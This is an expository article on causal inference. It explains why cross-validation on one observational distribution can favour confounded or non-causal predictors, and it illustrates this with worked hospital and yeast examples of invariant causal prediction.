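# Invariant prediction, and why cross-validation fails when only one observational distribution is available

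## Background on prediction, intervention and cross-validation

Invariant prediction is an approach in statistics and machine learning for finding predictors whose relation to a target stays the same across several settings, such as different laboratories, hospitals or years. The practical motivation is to know when people can still rely on a model that predicts well on held-out data after a doctor changes the treatment or a factory replaces a machine.

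Cross-validation, the usual check on a predictive model, trains the model on part of the data, measures its error on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. It estimates the error on new data from the same distribution, but changing a treatment or machine may produce data from a different one.

### Seeing a value and setting it

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows the difference. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her likely to grab a banana on the way to work and likely to get a migraine. The banana has no effect on her migraines. She is deficient on 20% of days. On those days, she has a 90% chance of grabbing a banana and a 90% chance of getting a migraine; on all other days, each chance is 10%.

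Over 1,000 days, Cheryl is deficient on 200 and eats a banana on 180 of those. She also eats a banana on 80 of the other 800 days. She has a migraine on 170 of the 260 days with a banana (65%) and on 90 of the 740 days without one (12%). So a colleague who watches Cheryl's breakfast can predict her migraines fairly well. The rule "migraine if banana, otherwise none" is right on 820 of the 1,000 days.

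Now suppose someone gives Cheryl a banana every morning, whatever her potassium level. She is still deficient on 200 days and gets 260 migraines, a rate of 26%. The colleague's rule now predicts a migraine every day, so it is right only 26% of the time, although Cheryl's health has not changed. If someone instead took away all her bananas, the migraine rate would still be 26%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this. p(y | x) is the distribution of the target Y among cases where X equals x. p(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside, usually called the interventional distribution. The observational distribution is the joint distribution of X and Y when nobody intervenes. For Cheryl, the probability of a migraine is 0.65 when we observe a banana and 0.26 when we set one by intervention.

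The potassium deficiency is a confounder, a common cause of the predictor and the target. If Cheryl had recorded her potassium levels, she could have solved the puzzle, because the migraine rate on deficient days is 90% whether or not she eats a banana. The problem is harder when nobody has measured the confounder or even thought of it.

### Structural equations and causal graphs

A structural equation expresses a variable in terms of its direct causes and a noise term for whatever the model leaves out. Cheryl's case needs one equation for bananas and one for migraines, and potassium appears on the right-hand side of both.

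Unlike equations in ordinary algebra, these equations have a direction. The encyclopedia's other example is a gas grill, where Flame = Gas level × Igniter, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. Suppose the gas is on high and somebody overrides the burner so that the flame is low. We represent this by replacing the equation for the flame with Flame = 1 and leaving every other equation unchanged. The meat comes out rare, and the gas level stays high. Someone who only observed a low flame, with the igniter pressed, would have inferred that the gas was low.

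A causal graph shows the same system, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Cheryl's graph has one arrow from potassium to bananas and one from potassium to migraines. An intervention on bananas deletes the arrow from potassium to bananas. Randomised trials are designed to delete arrows in the same way. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect who does.

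Much of the theory uses a linear version. With d predictors X = (X₁, …, X_d), the equation for the target is

Y = X₁a₁ + … + X_d a_d + E, or in short Y = Xa + E,

where E collects all other influences on Y. The numbers a are the causal coefficients: set X to x, and Y becomes xa + E. If a confounder affects both X and E, however, an observed value of X also carries information about E, and the best linear prediction of Y from observed X uses different numbers. These are the regression coefficients ã. With a single predictor,

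ã = a + cov(X, E) / var(X),

and Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, gives the matrix version for many predictors. For bananas and migraines a is 0, while ã is about 0.53, the gap between 65% and 12%.

The distinction between prediction and intervention took a long time to settle. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, recounts a 1992 dispute between the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth. Goldberger read ax as the expected value of Y if x were fixed. Wermuth objected that ax is not the expected value of Y among cases with X = x. In Pearl's view both were correct, because they were talking about different distributions.

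### Least squares, ridge, lasso and overfitting

In practice an analyst has n rows of data and has to estimate coefficients from them. Take all variables as centred, so that each has mean zero. Least squares chooses the coefficients b that minimise the squared error on the data:

(1/(n−1)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢb)²

Here yᵢ is the target in row i and xᵢ the row's predictor values. In a finite sample, noise and predictors always correlate a little by chance, and least squares fits this chance correlation as if it were signal. This makes predictions much worse when there are few rows and many predictors. A model with as many free coefficients as rows can usually reproduce every target value in the data, including the noise, and then predict the next row badly, which is called overfitting. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that training error differs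 from error on new data because the noise that shapes the fit also enters the evaluation of it.

Ridge and lasso regression counter overfitting by charging for large coefficients:

ridge: minimise (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢb)² + λ Σⱼ bⱼ²

lasso: minimise (1/(n−1)) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢb)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

When the penalty λ is 0, ridge and lasso both reduce to least squares, and as λ grows the coefficients shrink towards zero. Lasso sets some of them to exactly zero, which ridge usually does not, so lasso gives a shorter and more readable list of predictors.

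Somebody has to choose λ, and the training error is useless for this, because it is always lowest at λ = 0.

A correlation between X and E can thus come from chance in a small sample or from a confounder. Chance correlation fades as the number of rows grows, but correlation from a confounder remains. With unlimited data, least squares converges to ã, which equals a only if X and E are uncorrelated.

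### How cross-validation works

The standard way to choose λ is k-fold cross-validation. With 1,000 rows and ten folds it goes like this:

1. Shuffle the rows and split them into ten folds of 100.
2. Set the first fold aside and fit the model, at one candidate value of λ, to the other 900 rows.
3. Predict the target in the 100 rows set aside and record each squared error.
4. Do the same with each other fold, so that every row serves once as a test case for a model that never used it.
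5. Average the 1,000 errors. The result is the cross-validation score of that λ.
6. Repeat for every candidate λ, keep the one with the lowest score, and refit the model at that λ to all 1,000 rows.

With ten folds, twenty candidate values of λ would take 200 fits, plus the final one. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case in which each fold holds a single row. Lei traces the idea of splitting the data to Larson, who pointed out in 1931 that people ordinarily use a regression equation on data other than those it came from. Stone and Geisser turned the idea into a general method in the mid-1970s.

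O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, define the target of cross-validation as the expected loss on a held-out observation, for a model fitted to a given number of other observations, when all of them come independently from one population. The expectation is over the training sample as well as the held-out observation, so the score describes how such models perform on average over training sets from that population. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least squares in a linear model with normally distributed noise of constant variance, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the true error of the fitted model, given the predictor values. In that setting, a good score is therefore no evidence that the fitted model has a lower error than average.

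The usual error bars can also be too narrow, because cross-validation uses every row for both training and testing. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 rows and 1,000 predictors, intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

These are difficulties in estimating a quantity precisely. Whether it is the right quantity is a separate matter, and for that two definitions help. The statistical risk of coefficients b is the expected squared error when X and Y both come from the observational distribution:

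statistical risk = E[(Y − Xb)²], with Y from p(y | x)

Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, set beside it a causal risk. The values of X keep their usual distribution, but somebody now sets them from outside:

causal risk = E[(Y − Xb)²], with Y from p(y | do(x))

In the linear model, the regression coefficients ã minimise the statistical risk, and the causal coefficients a minimise the causal risk. Cross-validation with squared-error loss estimates the statistical risk.

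It does so only if the held-out rows come from the distribution in which the model will be used. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), the held-out part can stand in for new data if the data are independent and identically distributed, and sometimes under weaker assumptions. The method is popular largely because it requires little else. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses that, for test sets in general, an evaluation is valid for any model, learning algorithm and training set if the test cases are a random sample from the target distribution. But this is an assumption about how the data were collected, and nothing guarantees that it holds.

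An intervention breaks this assumption more or less by definition. Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2022) argue in *Quantitative probing* that intervening changes the process that generates the data, which generally changes the distribution. If we hold out 100 of Cheryl's 1,000 ordinary days at random, the banana rule will again be right on about 82 of them. Neither part of the data includes mornings on which someone else hands her the banana.

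### Environments and invariance

One remedy is to collect data under more than one set of conditions. An environment is a setting with its own distribution of X and Y. Suppose Cheryl spends a few months in a hotel that puts a banana on every breakfast plate. At home, 65% of banana days bring a migraine, and at the hotel 26% do. In both places, she gets a migraine on 90% of potassium-deficient days and 10% of other days, so potassium is an invariant predictor and the banana is not. An analyst with no record of potassium could still compare the two environments and see that the link between bananas and migraines changes, while the overall migraine rate stays at 26%.

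This rests on the principle that a causal mechanism keeps working the same way when something disturbs other parts of the system. The principle's history begins in economics in 1943, when Trygve Haavelmo asked what would happen to consumption and investment if a government held national income at a fixed level. He answered by changing the equation that determines income and leaving the others alone. Pearl traces the idea from there to Strotz and Wold, who in 1960 removed the equation altogether, and then to the graphical version of the 1990s, in which an intervention deletes arrows. The do-notation came out of that work.

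In 1944 Haavelmo called the principle autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch, and explained it with a car. Test drives on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. The relation is good enough for driving on that road, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold after such changes, so they are more autonomous. The wider the range of changes a relation would withstand, the more autonomous it is.

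Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from observed persistence. A relation may hold through years of data only because nothing happened in those years that would have upset it. One cannot tell whether this is so from the equation alone, because two equations of the same form can fit the same data even though only one of them would still hold under a new policy.

Later writers discussed much the same property as "modularity" or "stability". For most of this time it was something researchers assumed about a causal model they already had. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the reasoning round and used invariance across environments as evidence about which predictors are causes. They assume that some set S of the predictors satisfies, in every environment e,

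Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ),

with the same function g everywhere, and with noise εᵉ that has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the predictors in S. The distribution of the predictors may change from one environment to the next in any way at all. In other words, the distribution of Y given the predictors in S is the same in all environments.

The complete set of direct causes of Y meets this requirement if no environment interferes with Y itself and no hidden confounder links Y to those causes. The first condition fails if the hotel also hands out migraine pills. The second is harder to check, and Peters and colleagues mostly assume that there are no hidden confounders. An incomplete set of direct causes may also fail to meet the requirement.

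The invariance requirement relies on differences between environments to rule out sets of predictors. If there is only one environment, or if all environments have the same distribution, it rules out very little. Peters and colleagues note that in this case, if the predictors and target are jointly normal, every subset of the predictors satisfies the requirement, whether or not its members cause the target.

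## A small system in which cross-validation picks the wrong predictor

With only one environment, the invariance requirement rules out almost no sets of predictors. Ordinary cross-validation still picks a set, but in the two-predictor system below, its choice fails in the next environment. A reader can check every number with a calculator.

### A blood marker in two hospitals

Let Y be the severity of an infection, X₁ the dose of the pathogen that the patient took in, and X₂ a laboratory reading of a blood marker that rises with severity:

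Y = X₁ + e

X₂ = Y + u

Here e is everything else that affects severity, and u is the laboratory's measurement error. All variables have mean zero, and X₁, e and u are independent. The variance of e is 1 in every hospital. Hospital A has a good laboratory and patients with fairly similar doses, so var(u) = 0.25 and var(X₁) = 1. Hospital B has a poor laboratory and more varied patients, so var(u) = 4 and var(X₁) = 4. The dose affects severity and the marker does not, so the causal coefficients are (1, 0) in both hospitals.

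Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, use the same two equations as their first example. To see what least squares does with them, start from X₁ as a prediction of Y. The part of Y still missing is e. The difference X₂ − X₁ equals e + u, so it is a noisy reading of exactly that missing part, and the best linear guess of e is k(X₂ − X₁) with k = 1/(1 + var(u)). This gives

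prediction = (1 − k)X₁ + kX₂

expected squared error = (1 − k)² + k² var(u)

In hospital A, k is 0.8, the regression coefficients are (0.2, 0.8), and the error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. In hospital B, k is 0.2, the coefficients are (0.8, 0.2), and the error is 0.8. A model that uses only X₁ has coefficient 1 and error 1 in both hospitals, because its prediction is off only by e.

An analyst who runs ten-fold cross-validation on data from hospital A alone is comparing 0.2 with 1. With 1,000 rows, the two scores would usually fall within 10% of those values, far enough apart that the analyst keeps the marker. This is the right decision for the next patient in hospital A, because a precise blood test predicts severity better than the dose does.

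Then hospital B adopts the model. Its error there is 0.04 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.6, thirteen times the cross-validation score, while the model with X₁ alone still has an error of 1. The infection works the same way in both hospitals, but B's laboratory is less precise, and the model puts most of its weight on the laboratory result.

The causal risk ranks the two models the same way without a second hospital. If someone intervened to set both predictors in hospital A, the marker would carry no information about e. The two-predictor model would then have a causal risk of 1.8, compared with 1 for the model with X₁ alone.

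### Shuffled rows and whole environments

Suppose the analyst now gets equally many rows from both hospitals, pools them and shuffles. The average of var(u) over the pool is 2.125, so k is 0.32. The fitted coefficients are (0.68, 0.32) and the error is 0.68. This is still below 1, so the marker stays in the model even though the data cover a second environment. Every fold contains roughly the same even mix of the two hospitals, so the score estimates the error on new patients from that mix.

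In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object to shuffling for this reason, and describe it as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This discarded the information about what is stable across writers.

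Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation fits the model in one hospital and tests it in the other. Fitting in A and testing in B gives an expected squared error of 2.6, and fitting in B and testing in A gives 0.64 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.65, for a mean of 1.625. X₁ alone has an error of 1 in both tests, so this time cross-validation drops the marker. The table lists the expected squared errors for all four possible sets of predictors, assuming enough rows to fit each model accurately.

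| Predictors | Random folds in A | Random folds in the pool | Fit in A, test in B | Fit in B, test in A | Mean of the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.00 | 3.50 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.500 |
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| X₂ | 0.22 | 1.32 | 3.22 | 0.47 | 1.847 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 | 0.65 | 1.625 |

The pooled column and the last column use the same patients but lead to different models. Data from several environments help only if the folds are split by environment or the criterion that scores the models accounts for the environments.

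Data from real hospitals show a similar contrast. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of classifier to recognise diagnoses. They treated each source in turn as the new hospital and trained on the other four. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. With all diagnoses weighted equally, cross-validation on four random folds overestimated the AUC at the new source by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the classifier. When the folds were whole sources, the average error was between −0.03 and +0.004. These estimates usually varied more, as one might expect with only four sources to leave out, but their overall error was smaller for every classifier.

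An analyst with a single source has no such option. Leinonen and colleagues also trained on one source at a time and compared the ordinary five-fold cross-validation score with performance on the other four sources. The score was too optimistic on average in 39 of 40 combinations of source, classifier and measure.

### When leaving out an environment is not enough

The mean of 1.625 averages two folds that favour different models. The second fold alone would have favoured the marker, with an error of 0.47 for the marker by itself and 0.65 for the two-predictor model. A model fitted in B gives the marker a small weight, and it does even better when the laboratory improves. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey of methods for predicting in unseen settings, warns that results from this kind of validation depend heavily on which environment is held out.

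*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that every method of selecting a model needs an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Validation on pooled data suits a test environment that resembles the training mix. Leave-one-environment-out validation assumes that past and future environments are drawn from the same distribution, and aims at good average performance over that distribution. Weighting the two folds equally therefore assumes that the next hospital is as likely to resemble A as B. If the test in A were given more than about 81% of the weight, the model with the marker alone would be selected. An analyst who expected nearly all future hospitals to have good laboratories would be right to keep the marker.

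The result also depends on how different the environments are. The model fitted in A beats X₁ alone in any hospital where var(u) is below 1.5. If hospital B had var(u) = 1 instead of 4, the two test errors would be 0.68 and 0.31, and leave-one-environment-out would keep the marker. If the analyst then refitted the model on both hospitals and used it in a third where var(u) is 10, the error would be 3.9.

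Arjovsky and colleagues use a more extreme version of the system, in which var(u) is 1 and the variances of X₁ and e are both 10 in one environment and both 20 in the other. The least-squares weight on X₂ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Leaving out each environment in turn gives the two-predictor model errors of about 0.99 and 0.93, against 20 and 10 for X₁ alone, so cross-validation keeps X₂ by a wide margin. But they want a predictor that still works after any change to the equation for X₂, even one that sets X₂ to a million, and only the model with X₁ alone does.

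Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation compares errors, so a predictor can pass even when its relation to the target changes. In the milder pair of hospitals, the coefficients still move from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5). A formal invariance test, such as the one Peters and colleagues developed, checks for such changes directly.

Another option is to leave the folds mixed and change the criterion. For any coefficients b₁ and b₂ in the original two hospitals,

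error in B − error in A = 3(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + 3.75 b₂²

This difference is zero at (1, 0) and positive everywhere else, so minimising it recovers the causal coefficients. The pooled fit (0.68, 0.32) has errors of 0.49 in A and 0.87 in B, a difference of 0.38. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, choose their tuning parameter in roughly this way. They split the rows of both environments into folds, but score each candidate by a held-out measure based on the difference between the two environments' risks.

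*Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (2017) applies a related idea to randomised experiments. It splits each experiment's data into two folds and uses the experiments to score models. Averaged over 500 simulations, the ordinary cross-validation loss selected almost no regularisation, while the new score selected strong regularisation, much closer to the amount that minimised the error in the causal effects.

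None of this guarantees better choices in practice. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule for choosing among 64 configurations of an image classifier. The rule shortlists 16 by pooled validation, then picks the one with the best leave-one-environment-out score after a deduction for uneven results. Zaveri fixed the rule before looking at two new image collections, which had 14 target environments in total. The rule did better than pooled validation in five environments and worse in nine. The average gain was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0, so the rule could have a modest benefit or do modest harm.

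One possible reason, which Zaveri raises, is that the shifts among the observed environments did not resemble the shift to the new one. Another is that the candidates were too similar. They were all the same network fitted to the same images, with different learning rates, dropout rates and similar settings. If they all relied on the unstable part of the image to about the same degree, no scoring method could remove that reliance the way dropping X₂ did in the hospital example.

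### Two worlds with the same data

An analyst with data only from hospital A cannot tell that keeping the marker is a mistake. If all the variables are normally distributed, a different system, in which the substance in the blood worsens the infection, produces the same data. In this second system, X₂ equals X₁ plus noise of variance 1.25, and Y = 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂ plus noise of variance 0.2. The means, variances and correlations are unchanged, but the coefficients (0.2, 0.8) are now causal, so cross-validation picks the right predictor. Data from hospital B would distinguish the two systems, because only in the second would the coefficients still be (0.2, 0.8) there.

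A single predictor is enough to make the argument general. Let Z have variance 1, let X equal Z when nobody intervenes, and let the noise have variance 1 and be independent of Z. We observe only X and Y.

- World 1: Y = X + noise.
- World 2: Y = Z + noise, and X has no effect on Y.

World 2 is Cheryl's situation with the banana and the migraine. Since X and Z are equal in every observed row, the two worlds have the same observational distribution. In both, the statistical risk is 1 for the predictor with slope 1 and 2 for the predictor that always outputs 0.

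Now somebody sets X from outside, independently of Z but still with variance 1. In world 1, Y depends on X, so the risks stay at 1 and 2. In world 2, Y still depends on Z. The slope-1 predictor's error is now Z − X + noise, which has variance 3. The error of the predictor that always predicts 0 is Z + noise, so its risk is still 2. The best choice is therefore slope 1 in world 1 and slope 0 in world 2.

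A given dataset is equally probable in both worlds, so any rule that uses a dataset to choose between these two predictors, with or without a random element, returns slope 1 with the same probability p in both. The rule is right with probability p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2. No rule can therefore be reliably right in both worlds, regardless of the number of rows.

More data can make cross-validation more likely to pick the wrong predictor. If the variables are normal, the expected gap between the two cross-validation scores is about four standard errors with 100 rows, so cross-validation picks slope 1 nearly every time. With more rows, it becomes practically certain to pick slope 1, which is the wrong choice in world 2.

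There is a whole range of worlds between these two and beyond them. Let Y = aX + (1 − a)Z + noise, for any number a. The observational distribution is the same for every a. For a predictor with slope b, a general formula of Vankadara and colleagues reduces here to

statistical risk = (b − 1)² + 1

causal risk = (b − a)² + (1 − a)² + 1

Only the second line contains a, and cross-validation estimates the first. The confounding strength ζ is the share of the regression coefficient due to confounding. Here ζ = 1 − a, so it is 0 in world 1 and 1 in world 2, and the data are equally compatible with both values.

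An analyst could hedge with b = 0.5. The causal risk would then be 1.25 in world 1 and 2.25 in world 2, each 0.25 above the best possible. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives b = 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 would produce this hedge. But cross-validation would set the penalty λ to 0, since any shrinkage raises the statistical risk. Janzing calls cross-validation "pointless" for choosing the penalty when the aim is causal and only one distribution is available.

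Such ties are the normal case, not an artefact of making X an exact copy of Z. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues as showing that observational data underdetermine the answers to interventional questions for almost all causal models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) treats observation as the special case of an intervention that changes nothing. A complete account of what happens under interventions therefore includes the observational distribution, but in general that account cannot be recovered from the observational distribution alone.

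The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but answering the interventional ones takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the system's size. The gap remains even with infinite observational data. Some effects can still be determined from observational data once the analyst supplies a causal graph, and algorithms exist to identify which ones.

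### What would break the tie

A second distribution can separate the two worlds, but only if X no longer copies Z exactly. If Z merely varies more in the new environment and X still copies it, the regression slope is 1 in both worlds. Suppose instead that X = Z + w in the new environment, where w is independent noise of variance 1. The slope then stays at 1 in world 1 but falls to 0.5 in world 2. Nobody needs to know what w is or to have planned it. However, the analyst must assume that Y responds to its causes in the same way in the new environment, because a weaker effect of X on Y in world 1 could also lower the slope to 0.5.

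A randomised experiment on X is the cleanest version because it removes the link completely. The error on held-out experimental rows then estimates the causal risk itself, which is 1 against 2 in world 1 and 3 against 2 in world 2. *Evaluation of Causal Structure Learning Algorithms via Risk Estimation* (2020) uses held-out interventional data to assess causal models. It adds that a good causal model may have to handle interventions for which no data exist.

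Measuring potassium solved Cheryl's puzzle because she ate bananas on some days when she was not deficient. Measuring Z would not be enough here, because X and Z are equal in every observed row. Knowing the time order would not be enough either, since it can rule out that Y causes X but cannot rule out world 2, where the common cause comes before both.

Without a second distribution, the analyst has to add an assumption. Assuming there is no hidden confounder is enough to select world 1, and people make this assumption, often without noticing, when they read a regression coefficient as a causal effect. A weaker assumption is that the mechanisms are independent, which constrains how the causal coefficients and the confounding are related. This leaves *a* undetermined when there is only one predictor, but with many predictors it can make some values of ζ more plausible than others.

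## Yeast gene deletions and invariant causal prediction

An analyst with data from two environments can check each possible set of predictors and discard those whose relation to the target changes between them. Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called invariant causal prediction, proved a guarantee for it, and tested it on yeast, where gene deletions provide a way to check the answers.

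### The procedure

In a linear system, the invariance requirement becomes

Y = Xγ + ε,

where the coefficients γ are the same in every environment and are zero outside some set S* of the predictors, normally the direct causes of Y. The procedure has three steps:

1. For every set of predictors, including the empty set, test whether a regression of Y on that set has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals in all environments. The residuals are the parts of Y that the regression leaves unexplained.
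2. Accept every set that passes.
3. Return the predictors that belong to all accepted sets.

Each test has a level α, often 0.05, which is the highest chance it may have of rejecting a set that really is invariant.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. The first leaves out each environment in turn, fits the regression on the others, predicts the target in the one left out, and compares the errors with those expected from the fit. This resembles leave-one-environment-out cross-validation, but a set of predictors passes if the errors agree with the fit, however large they are. The second version, which is faster, fits a single regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

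### The two hospitals again

In the hospital example, the dose X₁ affects severity Y, which affects the marker X₂. With enough rows to estimate everything accurately, the four sets compare as follows.

| Predictors | Coefficients in A | Coefficients in B | Residual variance in A | Residual variance in B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2.00 | 5.00 | fails |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | passes |
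| X₂ | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 2.22 | fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | fails |

Only {X₁} passes, so the procedure returns the dose. The marker's better predictions in hospital A play no part in this.

The result depends on what differs between the hospitals. Suppose doses vary equally in both, with var(X₁) = 1, and only the laboratories differ. The variance of Y is then 2 in both hospitals, so both the empty set and {X₁} pass. No predictor belongs to both sets, so the output is empty.

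This caution is justified because, if the variables are normal, the same data could come from a system in which severity affects X₁, with X₁ = 0.5Y plus noise of variance 0.5. An analyst may know that doses come before infections, but the procedure does not use such knowledge. Still, no accepted set contains the marker, so the marker is not a direct cause as long as S* is among the accepted sets.

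If instead doses vary more in hospital B but the laboratories are equally good, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, and the dose is the only predictor they share.

| What differs between the hospitals | Sets that pass | Output |
|---|---|---|
| doses and laboratories | {X₁} | X₁ |
| laboratories only | ∅, {X₁} | nothing |
| doses only | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ |
| nothing | all four | nothing |

The result in the third row depends on having a fair amount of data. When the marker is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.89 in one hospital and 0.95 in the other. With 50 rows from each, this gap is only about 1.2 standard errors, so {X₂} would usually pass too. Because {X₁} and {X₂} have no predictor in common, the output would again be empty.

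### Why the output contains only causes

The proof of the guarantee is short. S* really is invariant, so its test accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever S* is among the accepted sets, any predictor that belongs to all accepted sets also belongs to S*. Therefore

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ P(S* accepted) ≥ 1 − α.

No correction for multiple testing is needed, even though ten predictors require 1,024 tests, because the argument depends only on the test for S*. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the output.

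To get confidence intervals for the coefficients, the analyst computes ordinary intervals from the pooled data for each accepted set and gives every left-out predictor a coefficient of exactly 0. The final interval for a predictor covers its values from all accepted sets. It contains the true coefficient with probability at least 1 − 2α, because it can miss only if the test rejects S* or the interval computed from S* misses. When only the laboratories differ, the interval for the dose runs from 0 to slightly above 1, because both ∅ and {X₁} are accepted.

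An empty output never violates the guarantee, so a procedure that always returned nothing would satisfy it. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the procedure also finds some causes.

With a single environment, invariant causal prediction finds no causal predictors, because the empty set automatically passes the invariance test when there is no second distribution of Y to compare with the first. Splitting the rows of hospital A at random into two "environments" does not help, since both halves have the same distribution. Invariant causal prediction would still return nothing with probability at least 1 − α, while cross-validation on those rows would select the marker.

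### When the environments reveal all the causes

Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from a linear system with normal noise, the procedure can identify all direct causes of Y under any of several conditions. One is that each variable other than Y has an environment in which somebody sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean. Changing the variance of each variable's noise, one variable at a time, also works. Two environments are enough if the noise of all predictors changes at once by random amounts in the second.

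If one direct cause of Y receives an arrow from every other direct cause, a single intervention on it is enough to reveal the whole set, barring unlucky coincidences among the coefficients. The analyst does not need to know where the intervention took place.

In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows that under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all direct causes of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The direct causes are therefore the unique smallest invariant set. Adding variables that are not effects of Y keeps the set invariant, so the procedure has to intersect the invariant sets to isolate the direct causes.

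If the environments are less varied, an indirect cause can replace a direct one in an invariant set. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ and X₃ are the direct causes of Y, and X₂ affects Y only through X₃. The environments disturb X₁ and X₂ but do not change the link from X₂ to X₃. Both {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₃} are then invariant, so the procedure returns only X₁.

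### The yeast study

Peters and colleagues tested the method on real interventions by using it to find which yeast genes affect the activity of others. They used a 2014 data set by Kemmeren and colleagues, which gives the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 samples from strains that each lack one gene.

The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. Pooling the deletions made sense because each strain contributed only one row. The activity of the gene YMR321C, for example, clearly varies more among the deletion strains than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set of predictors fails the invariance test. Once the regression includes the gene YPL273W, the difference between the two environments is no longer significant.

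The strain that lacks a gene is needed to check any claim that the gene affects another, so it should not also be used to make that claim. Peters and colleagues split the deletions into three groups and looked for effects of the genes in each group using only the deletions in the other two. They also dropped any strain that lacked the target gene, since deleting the target is an intervention on Y. This is an unusual form of cross-validation because the held-out rows are interventions not used to fit the model.

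The 6,170 genes formed too many possible sets to test them all. For each target, a regression method first picked ten candidate genes, and the procedure then tested every set of at most three of them, 176 sets in all. The researchers used the faster test and set the significance level so that, if all assumptions held, the chance of any false claim in the whole study would be at most 1%. They also discarded targets that no set fitted well, and kept only results with a single identified cause.

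Eight gene pairs remained that could be checked against the held-out deletions. A pair counted as correct if deleting the first gene visibly changed that gene's own activity and pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. Six of the eight pairs met this standard. About 9.2% of all pairs meet it, so eight random guesses would include at least six correct pairs about once in 70,000 tries.

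The rival methods had to name their eight strongest pairs.

| Method | Correct pairs out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction, either test | 6 |
| Causal graphs fitted to both kinds of data (GIES) | 2 |
| Causal graphs fitted to ordinary yeast only (IDA) | 2 |
| Strongest correlations, both kinds of data | 2 |
| Strongest correlations, ordinary yeast only | 1 |

Random guessing gets two or fewer pairs right about 95% of the time, so none of the competing methods clearly beat it. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because its faster version determined how many pairs each method had to select.

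Eight pairs are also a small sample and, if treated as independent trials, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The results also depended on the details of the analysis. With a different way of picking the candidate genes, five of eight pairs were correct. With a looser requirement on how well a model must fit, the faster test selected 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. These results are still far better than guessing, but they contain many more errors than expected if the method had the 1% chance of making any error that it is meant to have.

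Even the two misses in the main analysis are more than one would expect from the guarantee. Peters and colleagues think the data probably violate some assumptions, such as linearity or the absence of hidden variables. They also mention that a deletion may have changed other parts of the gene network, or that a correct pair may have failed the check by chance.

The procedure also found only eight results. There are about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, and by the 9.2% figure more than 800,000 of them count as effects. Eight is very few, even though many of these effects are presumably indirect and the researchers deliberately kept only the simplest results.

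### Hidden confounders

Yeast cells have many unmeasured common causes. If a hidden confounder links Y to one of its direct causes, the set of measured direct causes may fail the test. Often every other set fails too, and the output is empty. Another set might pass instead, but Peters and colleagues show that every variable in the output is still a direct or indirect cause of Y, given unlimited data and no effects that cancel out exactly.

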